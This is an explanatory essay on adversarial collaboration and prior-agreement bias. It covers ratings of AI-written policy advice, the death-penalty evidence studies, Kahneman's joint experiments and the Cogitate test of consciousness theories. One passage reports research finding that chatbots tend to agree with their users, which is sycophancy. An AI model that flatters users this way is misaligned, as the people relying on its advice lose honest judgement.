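# Adversarial collaboration between evaluators who disagree: can jointly agreed criteria keep prior opinions out of ratings of AI advice?

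## Why opponents agree on the test first

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views on a question agree beforehand on a fair test, carry it out together and publish the result whoever it favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and promoted it as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles and angry replies. It has been used mostly in psychology. A newer use would be rating advice written by AI systems, because raters often hold strong views on the subject before they read the advice.

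Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether to cap rents, and the system writes a memo recommending a cap. Two evaluators rate the memo. One, who has argued for rent caps for years, gives it 8 out of 10, while the other, who has argued against them for just as long, gives it 4. Each can point to passages that justify their score.

The council can't find out who rated the memo well by waiting, as it could with a weather forecast. Suppose it adopts the cap and rents rise by 6% over three years. The supporter says they would have risen by 12% without it. The opponent thinks 3%, because builders would have put up more flats. Nobody can observe the same city in the same years without the cap, or with it if the council had rejected the memo. The two evaluators could look at other cities, but they will argue over which ones are similar enough, probably along the same lines as before. Some of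 the memo's claims can still be checked, such as a vacancy rate it cites or a forecast of building permits, but its recommendation depends on comparing the same city with and without the cap.

An evaluator's prior is what they believed about rent caps before opening the memo. Prior-agreement bias is the tendency to rate advice or evidence higher because its conclusion matches one's prior. The scores of 8 and 4 do not prove this bias, since one evaluator may have read the memo better than the other. Detecting it requires many raters and a way to hold the quality of the advice equal. The agreement gap is then the average rating from people who share the advice's conclusion minus the average from people who reject it.

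### What the method asks of both sides

The Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps feuding scholars in the social and behavioural sciences run such studies, takes its rules from Kahneman. Each side has to describe the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair. Before any data exist, they design a test together that both agree is fair and could change their minds. They then publish jointly, whatever the result. Many collaborations also appoint a neutral arbiter, accepted by both sides, who settles disputes over design and often runs the study.

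Much of the work is finding a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's view on the main dispute. "Are rent caps good?" is too broad to test. Whether building permits fall in the three years after a cap could be a crux, if the supporter accepts that a steep fall would weaken the case for caps. When the task is to rate a document, the jointly designed test would be a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes each score level and, if raters combine the scores, fixes their weights. A rubric is pre-agreed if both sides accept it before seeing the material.

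Pre-registration also fixes the test in advance, since researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data, but a team can do it alone and write a plan that suits its own theory. *Keep your enemies close*, an article in favour of adversarial collaboration, argues that open-science rules in general cannot stop researchers from picking definitions that protect a favoured theory from failure. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), partly address this problem by pre-registering the predictions of several rival theories and testing them in one design, though their approach does not require each theory's defenders to approve the test. In a debate before a judge, each side argues for its own answer and the judge decides, so the debaters never have to agree on what would count as losing. In red-teaming, people attack a plan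 or a system to find its faults, but they need not hold an opposing view, and nobody promises to change their mind.

### Supporters and opponents of the death penalty

The classic evidence that prior opinions affect judgements of quality comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared states with and without the penalty. The experimenters varied which method supported deterrence from student to student. Students saw each study's result first, then read a fuller account of its method, including criticisms,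 and rated how well the researchers had done the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

In 2014 the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the exercise online, as one arm of a larger experiment, with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. The ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study came out like this:

| Experiment and study rated | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents | Agreement gap |
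|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1979, study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2014, study finding deterrence | 4.02 | −0.56 | 4.58 |
| 2014, study finding no deterrence | 0.78 | 2.25 | 1.47 |

The 1979 opponents disliked both studies, so the gap should not be computed from a single document, which would mix prior-agreement bias with one group's general severity. Averaging over two documents with opposite conclusions cancels out the severity. The averaged gap is 2.45 points in 1979 and about 3.0 in 2014, on a scale spanning 16 points.

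Professional evaluators show the same tendency as students and online volunteers. *Publication Prejudices*, an experiment on peer review, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective, and they agreed poorly with one another.

Lord and colleagues' second and more famous conclusion, that reading mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, has held up much less well. Their students all read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the students reported their own changes of mind. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies on each side a person read. By the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised support for the death penalty by 0.682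 points among supporters and 0.227 among opponents, on a seven-point scale. Both changes were in the direction of the evidence, but the opponents' change is too small to distinguish from zero, so for them the result is evidence against backlash but doesn't show much persuasion. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reports the same pattern of small movements towards the evidence across many policy issues. The exception seems to be narrow. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against people's most deeply held positions and found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

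A reader can give a study a low rating and still learn from it. An opponent's low rating of AI advice is weak evidence that the advice failed to shift the opponent's views, and even weaker evidence that the advice was bad.

### Whether marking down unwelcome evidence is a mistake

Discounting a surprising result can be rational. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are unsound and equally likely to report either answer. A sound study would then report deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, against 0.5 for an unsound one. By Bayes' rule, a study that reports deterrence has a 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%, chance of being sound. A study that reports no deterrence has a 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%, chance. A rater who is 80% sure of the opposite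 gets the same two numbers reversed, so the two raters disagree about which study to trust even though neither has made an error.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends the discounting on different grounds. He imagines Cebes, who doubts that souls are immortal, listening to Socrates argue that they are. Cebes might reject the argument just because he thinks its conclusion is false, which Kelly calls dogmatism and does not defend. Or his doubt might make him examine the argument more closely, until he finds a real equivocation in it. That flaw is then his reason for rejecting the argument, and it is as good a reason as if a believer in immortality had found it. Similarly, someone who doubts that the death penalty deters murder, and hears that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders, will look for another explanation. If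 they find a plausible one, the figures really do support deterrence less than they seemed to.

Kelly's description of what people do fits the evidence. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) report two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

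Both defences help justify the evaluator's reasoning but do little to justify the rating. The council wants to use the score to judge the memo. If the score also reflects the evaluator's opinion of rent caps, a different evaluator would have given the same text a different score, and a council that shares the opinion will count it twice. This is true even if the evaluator reasoned well. Kelly himself raises the concern that people examine agreeable evidence too little, which matters a good deal in the 1979 design. The experimenters swapped the methods between results, so the flaws that students found in the unwelcome study were, on average, just as present in the welcome one, where the students did not object to them.

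One reason to include opponents as well as neutral people is that each opponent will look for faults where the other has stopped looking.

### Ratings of AI that agrees with the user

People's prior opinions are also related to how they judge AI systems. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, recruited 1,000 people in the UK and recorded their opinions on one of five topics, including higher taxes for the rich and quotas for women in leadership. Each participant then discussed the topic for a few minutes with a version of GPT-5 randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposal. The more a participant favoured the proposal beforehand, the more competent they found the model arguing for it (a correlation of 0.23) and the less competent they found the model arguing against it (−0.20). The correlations for trust were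 0.29 and −0.24. A stronger case on one side cannot explain these results, because participants' prior opinions were related to their ratings of both models.

These correlations are modest, with prior opinion accounting for 4 or 5% of the variation in the competence ratings. People who disagreed with the model also had a different conversation from people who agreed with it, so some of the gap may reflect a less pleasant conversation. But participants called the agreeing model more persuasive even though they changed their opinions more after talking to the disagreeing one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ratings measured quality.

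A chatbot can score well without flattering the rater. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a balanced chatbot earned an average trust score of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined conversations on 30 decision tasks and found that in all 30, an ordinary chatbot was more likely to agree with its users than to disagree. If the person who asked for the advice also rates it, a high score may reflect little more than the chatbot's agreement with them.

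### Where a prior can enter

An overall score hides several decisions, and an evaluator's prior opinion can influence each one. Suppose, for example, that the two rent evaluators agree the memo deserves 9 out of 10 for its treatment of sitting tenants' security and 3 for its treatment of the effect on new construction.

- **The choice of criteria.** The supporter might never have listed new building at all, and the opponent might have left out sitting tenants.
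- **The weights.** If the supporter puts 80% of the weight on tenants, the memo gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. If the opponent puts 80% on building, it gets 4.2. Rounded, those are the 8 and the 4 they started with, and they have not disagreed about a single sentence of the memo.
- **The scoring of each criterion.** With equal weights both arrive at 6. But the supporter may read the passage on building generously and give it 5, while the opponent finds holes in the passage on tenants and gives it 7. The totals are now 7 and 5.
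- **The overall verdict.** Asked whether the council should rely on the memo, an evaluator can accept every score and still answer from conviction.

Agreement in advance directly fixes only the criteria and their weights. Describing each score level can narrow the room for judgement, but somebody still has to read the memo and decide which description fits. The two sides could also agree to treat the weighted total as the verdict, but an evaluator who dislikes the total can then go back and lower a score, so prior opinion enters through the scoring instead. One person can also commit to criteria alone, by stating which criteria count and how much before seeing what is to be judged. This commitment likewise directly fixes only the criteria and weights, and experimenters have tried it on hiring decisions.

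How much a pre-agreed rubric could achieve therefore depends on where most of the bias enters. The death penalty experiments cannot settle that, because they asked for one broad judgement of how well the researchers had done the study, and bias could have entered that judgement at any stage. Eder and colleagues gave all participants the same list of items to rate, and the ratings still correlated with prior opinion. However, the items were broad impressions, such as the chatbot's competence, so participants still had to choose their own criteria for each one. The findings of Edwards and Smith are less encouraging for rubrics. If people mainly search harder for faults in what they already reject, the bias arises during scoring, and two opponents could agree on every criterion and weight and still give different scores.

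## Kahneman's collaborations on judgement and happiness

Researchers who agree on an experiment may still disagree about what its result means. Kahneman took part in several adversarial collaborations and described how he and his opponents reacted to results they disliked.

Kahneman named adversarial collaboration but did not invent it. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards a goal if they help to set it. Erez had found that participation improved commitment and performance, while Latham had found that assigned goals worked about as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed four experiments together and published them in 1988. Both sets of earlier results were sound, and most of the conflict came from how each of them assigned goals. Erez told participants their goal in a brief instruction, while Latham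 also gave them reasons for it and encouraged them to accept it, which made his assigned goals more effective. Smaller differences also mattered, such as how hard the goals were and whether participants had already set goals of their own.

Thirteen years later, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) presented adversarial collaboration as a new way to resolve scientific debates. After Locke told them about the earlier work, they conceded in an *Erratum* of November 2001 that the method, "though good, is not new".

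### Linda and the bank tellers

The 2001 dispute began with a puzzle about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second. This is a conjunction error, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable than the first. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky attributed the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable a description is by how closely Linda resembles the typical person who fits it.

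The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink or disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. When the same people estimated both categories, they mostly obeyed the rule. Kahneman and Tversky replied that seeing both categories makes the rule obvious. In 1996 they asked separate groups about each category, and the average estimate was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

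Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's student, thought the word "and" had caused this. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone who is either, so some participants might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. He tested the idea on students in Munich, with 30 in each group. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, the group asked about bank tellers gave an average estimate of 132. The average rose to 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but it was only 125 when Hertwig replaced "and" with "who are" and asked about tellers "who are active in the feminist movement".

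Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled his participants. He too expected "who are" to remove the error, but he thought it would do so by pushing people towards the correct reading. To separate the two theories, Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that it would remove the error, and Kahneman that it would not. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, whom both men trusted, served as arbiter and collected the data.

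They added a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, whom people readily take for an artist but not for a Republican. The table gives the average estimates per 100 people from their study and from a larger replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The unlikely category is bank tellers for Linda and Republicans for James. A conjunction error appears when a combined category gets a clearly higher estimate than the unlikely category alone.

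| Story and experiment | Unlikely category alone | Combined with "and" | Combined with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, experiment 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Linda, experiment 2 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Linda, experiment 3 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Linda, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| James, experiment 1 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| James, experiment 2 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
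| James, experiment 3 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| James, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

In the first experiment, with about 108 students in each group, every participant estimated one of these categories and one unrelated "filler" category, such as high school teachers. For Linda, Kahneman's prediction about "and are" held. But "who are" also produced the error, with an average of 34.6, although both men had expected it not to. For James, no wording produced the error.

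The researchers suspected that the fillers had affected the results, because students had rated James more likely to be unemployed, a filler category, than to be an artist. Hertwig proposed a second experiment without fillers, with about 96 students in each group. The error persisted with "and" but vanished with "and are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman called the result a complete surprise. He suspected that people think more analytically when they see a single category, and proposed a third experiment in which about 40 students per group ranked the category against five fillers before giving estimates. The error appeared for both characters and both wordings.

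Each man had designed one extra experiment, and its results had favoured his own view. They agreed that fillers prompt people to compare categories and that comparison makes the error more likely. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that representativeness does not always prevail. They still disagreed about the main question. Kahneman held that the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted the ambiguity theory. Hertwig answered that ambiguity explained the second well and that fillers can create the error by themselves. Adding fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "and are" had barely moved.

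The replication suggests that both of their explanations were premature. Chandrashekar and colleagues left out the fillers, as in Hertwig's experiment, and recruited 1,032 people online, over 250 for each wording in the table. For Linda, the error appeared equally with "and" and "and are", which supports Kahneman. For James, it appeared with neither, which supports neither side, since even the wording that had more than doubled the estimate in 2001 no longer had that effect. The difference between "and" and "and are" that Hertwig and Kahneman had each tried to explain may have been a chance result. Both sides had approved the test, but its samples were too small to rule that out.

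### The protocol

Kahneman had written a protocol for such projects before this one, and Mellers and colleagues revised it in the light of what had gone wrong. It has eight steps:

1. A researcher who wants to attack a recent paper, in print or by experiment, first considers proposing joint research. If the theories or laboratory routines differ greatly, the two sides ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
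2. They agree on the details of a first study. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and says beforehand how it would interpret results that go against its theory. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results. They plan these studies together, and the arbiter settles disagreements.
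5. They commit to an article with everyone as an author. If they still disagree at the end, each side writes its own discussion, to a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side alone if the other stops cooperating, provided the article explains what happened.
7. They work quickly and to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that demands for major revisions could wreck the project.

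The second step of the protocol calls for a rough version of an update statement, a written record of how far each possible result would change a person's belief. It requires only a change "at least to some extent", so a person could later count a very small shift as a change of mind. That would be harder for someone who had written "from 80% to 50%" and then moved only to 78%.

The fourth step lets a side follow up on something it discovers only after seeing an unwelcome result, but only through a test that the other side helps to plan. Each side gets just one extra study, so the loser can't keep demanding more until one supports its view. The limit controls how long the dispute lasts and has little to do with whether the evidence is sufficient. Hertwig and Kahneman stopped after three experiments because they had agreed to, and they said they could easily imagine more.

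### Income and happiness

Kahneman's later dispute with the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth ended in much fuller agreement. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Average happiness rose with income and then flattened at around $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, by about the same amount each time income doubled.

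Mellers again helped the two sides work together, and *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes what they settled before the reanalysis. Both sides agreed that they had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's method measured it better. Kahneman therefore accepted that average happiness keeps rising with income. Killingsworth accepted that the 2010 plateau was real and that good data should reproduce it. To explain how both could be true, they guessed that the plateau applied only to an unhappy minority.

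They could check this in Killingsworth's data. After adjusting the 2010 threshold for inflation and for his income brackets, they divided the sample at $100,000. They then compared percentiles of happiness across incomes rather than averages. The 15th percentile is the score that 15% of people in an income bracket fall below. Up to $100,000, this score rose by about 1.3 points out of 100 with each doubling of income. Above $100,000 it rose by about 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the figures were 0.9 and 0.8, so there was no plateau. At the 85th percentile the rise was steeper above $100,000 than below it, which neither side had expected.

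They could also explain both earlier conclusions. In the Gallup survey, people with high incomes scored on average 89% of the maximum for positive feelings. A yes-or-no question about whether someone was happy yesterday can identify unhappy people but can't measure how happy the others are. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, and they were right that it stops falling at a certain income. Killingsworth missed the plateau because he looked only at averages, where faster gains among the happiest people offset the lack of gains among the unhappiest. All of these patterns are small. The correlation between average happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, and median happiness differed by only about five points between households earning $15,000 and those earning $250,000.

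This dispute was easier to settle than the one about Linda for several reasons. Each side already accepted the other's finding as valid, and the answer they found showed that each was partly right. They also had one large dataset that both considered better than the alternative, whereas Hertwig and Kahneman had to collect new data and disagreed about how the fillers affected it. Killingsworth and colleagues say they were also lucky that the two studies matched more closely than social scientists can normally expect. Nor did they have to persuade Deaton, one of the original opponents, who did not take part and has not endorsed the conclusions.

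Outsiders have since criticised choices that both sides accepted. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, used a standard statistical procedure on the same data to estimate the income at which the relationship between income and happiness changes. The estimate fell between $175,000 and $250,000, and above roughly $200,000 happiness was flat at every percentile he examined, including the happiest. The $100,000 threshold was a sensible way to test whether the 2010 plateau would reappear in the same place, but it was poorly suited to testing whether happiness levels off at any income. Bennedsen's own plateau rests on the roughly 9% of participants with household incomes of $250,000 or more, and he says it needs more research.

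Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to the claim that more income reduces the suffering of "the unhappy group" up to $100,000. The joint analysis did not adjust for other factors, such as poor health, that might affect both income and happiness. It also did not follow any group of people. The people at the 15th percentile of happiness among those earning $50,000 and among those earning $200,000 are different people, and a pay rise might move some unhappy people well up the ranking while leaving others where they were. The joint article says it describes only associations, but its opening question is whether larger incomes make people happier, which is a causal question.

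Agreement between opponents guards against choices that favour one of them, but it does little about assumptions they share. Two evaluators of a memo on rent caps could agree to count only evidence from the first three years after a cap, and so both miss an effect on construction that takes ten years to appear.

### Why people discount a test they accepted

Kahneman's first adversary was his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about 40 years before he gave the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* for the website Edge. They were studying visual perception together and disagreed about the role of attention. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. Later she designed a test of his theory and he accepted it, but when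 the result went against him, he too found a way to fit it to his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become that much cleverer when they have an unwelcome result to explain.

His explanation is that people reason forward from their theory to its predictions before an experiment, but can reason backward from the result afterwards. In a good test, the theory leads to the opponent's result only if it includes an extra assumption that is hard to think of in advance, so it is easier to accept the test for the time being. Once people know the result, it is much easier to find a slightly modified theory that fits it. They then think their only mistake was not noticing earlier that the experiment proved nothing. So a person may be sincere both when accepting the test and when later rejecting it.

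Some of this discounting is legitimate, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident in a theory and 20% in its rival. The theory gives a certain result a probability of 0.2, and the rival gives it 0.8. If the result occurs, confidence in the theory should fall to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. Now suppose the researcher thinks of a modified version of the theory that also gives the result a probability of 0.8, and that this version would have deserved 10 of the original 80 percentage points. Confidence in the theory in either form should then be (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 58%. The modified version reduces the drop from 30 points to about 22. To stay at 80%, the researcher would have to act as if the modified version had been the theory all along.

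Kahneman thought that, in general, "people don't change their minds" about anything that matters, and he included himself. He publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after other researchers discredited many of the studies behind it, yet he could not name one important opinion that he had given up as a result. After years of working together, he and Gary Klein agreed on three conditions for trusting expert intuition, but Klein still admired it and Kahneman was still critical of it.

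Kahneman still recommended adversarial collaboration. The three empirical collaborations he counted, on regret, on the Linda problem and with a group of British economists, all had messy results in which both sides made wrong predictions. He came to see this as a merit. Researchers left to themselves tend to choose experiments that will support their theories, often without noticing, whereas an opponent pushes for experiments likely to contradict them. Other scientists can then see which theory is being modified to explain away unfavourable results, even if its author never does. Kahneman also found that the adversaries ended up on friendlier terms.

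This is only Kahneman's recollection of a few projects, and participants' reports from the Pennsylvania project offer a broader check. His three cases also leave out the income study, in which he accepted in print that his best-known finding on happiness applied only to the unhappiest 15 to 20% of people. He may have found that easier to accept because the finding still held for that group.

### A rater who dislikes the agreed score

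Suppose the two rent evaluators agree that a memo deserves full marks on new construction if it cites evidence from at least two similar cities. One memo does so, recommends a cap and scores 8 out of 10. The opponent of caps then notices that both cities had many empty flats when they introduced caps, so a fall in building there would have been hard to detect. If Kahneman is right, the opponent probably wouldn't have thought of this while negotiating the rubric, and thinks of it now because the score is unwelcome. By Kelly's argument, that doesn't make it a bad objection. But the supporter of caps is happy with the 8 and won't look for objections, so those raised after scoring will tend to come from the evaluator who dislikes the score.

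An evaluator who does the scoring also has more control over the result than Hertwig or Kahneman had. Mellers collected the estimates, so the two men could argue about what the 40.2 meant but could not change it. An evaluator can lower the mark without anyone else knowing there was a dispute. One remedy is to have a neutral person, like Mellers, score the memo. If the opponents score it themselves, they could submit final marks and put any later objections in writing.

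As the protocol's fourth step suggests, each side could address those objections by proposing one new criterion after seeing the scores. The evaluators would then apply the new criteria to this memo and to another that recommends against a cap. If the second memo also relies on cities with many empty flats, it should lose marks for the same reason. The council could use the original score, the revised score and the objection that led to the revision, even if neither evaluator had changed their mind about rent caps.

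## The joint test of two theories of consciousness

Kahneman's collaborations involved a handful of people. Between 2018 and 2025 a much larger group, the Cogitate consortium, used the method to test two theories of consciousness with 256 participants. The researchers, including the leading defenders of both theories, agreed beforehand on the predictions and on which results would count as failures. Each theory failed at least one prediction that its defenders had accepted as important, but both sides said afterwards that the study largely supported them.

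### Two theories with separate evidence

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts from features that all experiences share, such as being unified. Someone looking at a red ball doesn't have one experience of red and another of roundness. Tononi infers that the physical system behind an experience must be unified too, meaning that its parts affect one another in ways that descriptions of the separate parts can't capture. A quantity called phi measures how unified a system is in this sense. Tononi and his colleagues think the dense, grid-like connections at the back of the brain, which handles vision and other senses, are best suited to producing a high phi. They therefore expect consciousness to depend mainly on that region.

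Global neuronal workspace theory, or workspace theory for short, whose chief architect is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, starts from what consciousness does. It holds that the brain processes most information unconsciously, in many places at once. A person becomes conscious of information only when it enters a "workspace", a network that broadcasts it to other regions for use in decisions and learning. Its entry causes a sudden surge of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an essential part of this network.

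Supporters of each theory had plenty of evidence. Experiments that asked people to report what they saw often found prefrontal activity, but critics objected that the activity might come from the reporting. Other experimenters showed each eye a different image, which made people see the two images alternately, and used eye movements to infer which one they were seeing. Early results from this method pointed to the back of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey by Itay Yaron, a doctoral student, of more than 400 experiments on consciousness. Yaron could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

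### Agreeing on what would count as failure

In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports IIT, brought 14 people, including Tononi and Dehaene, together for a weekend in Seattle. Three psychologists who had a history of challenging theories of consciousness, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, took charge of the project. Over the next nine months, they and the theorists worked out where the two theories' predictions differed. The group had also hoped to test a third family of theories, but could not find predictions that clearly separated that family from workspace theory, and left it to another collaboration.

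*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out two experiments. The theorists approved the predictions and the interpretation of each possible outcome. Researchers with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data in six laboratories. They used a third of the brain-scan data to choose the details of the analysis, registered those details, and ran the final analysis on the rest.

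In the first experiment, participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each lasting 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button when they saw either of two targets. In some rounds the targets were a face and an object, such as a particular clock, and letters were irrelevant to the task. In other rounds the targets were letters, so faces were irrelevant. This let the researchers look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a face whether or not the face mattered to the task.

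*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results. The team recorded brain activity in three ways, because each has different weaknesses. Functional MRI (120 people) locates activity well but tracks it slowly, while magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), tracks it quickly but locates it less well. Electrodes inside the skull (34 patients with epilepsy) do both well, but only where surgeons have placed them. The table shows each theory's three main predictions and what the team found.

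| Question | Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | IIT | Best at the back of the brain | Confirmed. From the electrodes, a program could tell faces from objects over 95% of the time and could tell which way a face pointed about 95% of the time |
| | Workspace theory | In the prefrontal cortex, for both the type of image and its orientation | Mixed. The program told faces from objects about 70% of the time (chance is 50%). It could not read orientation, except from MEG, where it managed 35% (chance is 33%) |
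| What happens while the image stays on screen? | IIT | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Passed. 25 of 657 electrodes showed this |
| | Workspace theory | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Failed. Many electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none of 655 showed both responses |
| Which regions act in step? | IIT | Areas specialised for faces or objects stay in step with early visual areas | Failed. They were in step only briefly |
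| | Workspace theory | Areas specialised for faces or objects are briefly in step with the prefrontal cortex | Not on the registered measure, but confirmed on an exploratory one |

Two of these results deserve less weight than the others. IIT passed on duration because of a lenient rule, under which a theory avoided failure if any one feature of the image behaved as predicted. Information about the type of image lasted, but information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, even though the face was still on screen. Workspace theory succeeded on the last question with a measure that the team added because the registered one had found no connection.

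The evidence for the two failures also differs in strength. The equipment is unlikely to explain why the second response predicted by workspace theory was missing, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same images appeared, and electrodes elsewhere detected responses when they disappeared. The evidence against IIT is less secure, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

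### Both camps claim support

The consortium first presented these results in June 2023, at an event in New York where a red and green scoreboard showed slightly more green for IIT. Melanie Boly, one of IIT's supporters, said on stage that the results supported the theory's claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is not necessary. Almost two years later, in the supplement to the *Nature* article, Boly, Koch and Tononi (2025) began their interpretation of the results with the same sentence.

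The experiment could not fully support that sentence. Participants saw every image clearly, so the researchers could not compare brain activity when people were conscious of an image with activity when they were not. Dehaene (2025) points out in his statement in the supplement that neurons in visual regions still respond selectively under general anaesthesia, so their activity alone does not show that someone is conscious. The consortium designed its second experiment to make the missing comparison by distracting people with a video game so that they would notice only some of the images.

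Dehaene stresses that the prefrontal cortex responded to faces and objects even when these were irrelevant to the task. He considers such positive results more important than the failures, which "do not seem insurmountable". In a lecture at the Collège de France (2026), he still taught that the prefrontal cortex contains a code for what people consciously perceive, even when they do not have to report it.

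Neither statement mentions any loss of confidence in a theory. Boly, Koch and Tononi come closest, granting that they may have predicted the wrong frequency of brain activity. Koch conceded a 25-year-old bet to the philosopher David Chalmers on the night of the New York event, but it was about whether scientists would have found the neural basis of consciousness by then, so losing it did not count against IIT in particular. Kahneman, who mentored the project's leaders, had warned them to expect his 15-point effect. Dehaene joked on stage that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice.

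The theorists had approved in advance which results would support, challenge or refute each theory. But they gave no update statement, so an outsider cannot tell whether Dehaene's confidence in his theory fell from, say, 90% to 80% or did not change.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, three months after the New York event, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that treated the results as a success for IIT, since the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims. They also objected to what the theory implies, for instance that a suitably wired grid of simple electronic components could be conscious while doing nothing.

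Several researchers with doubts about IIT still rejected the label. Chalmers thought it disproportionate and harmful to the field, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that IIT leads to testable predictions, even if nobody can yet test its core. Critics of IIT restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the real clash was between an approach to consciousness that starts from experience and one that starts from the brain's functions.

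The joint test gives some support to both IIT's defenders and its critics. The defenders made a risky prediction about which brain regions would synchronize their activity, let neutral laboratories test it and published the unwelcome result, which pseudoscientists don't usually do. But if they can drop that prediction without changing the rest of the theory, the critics are right that the experiment did not test its core.

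### Predictions on which little depended

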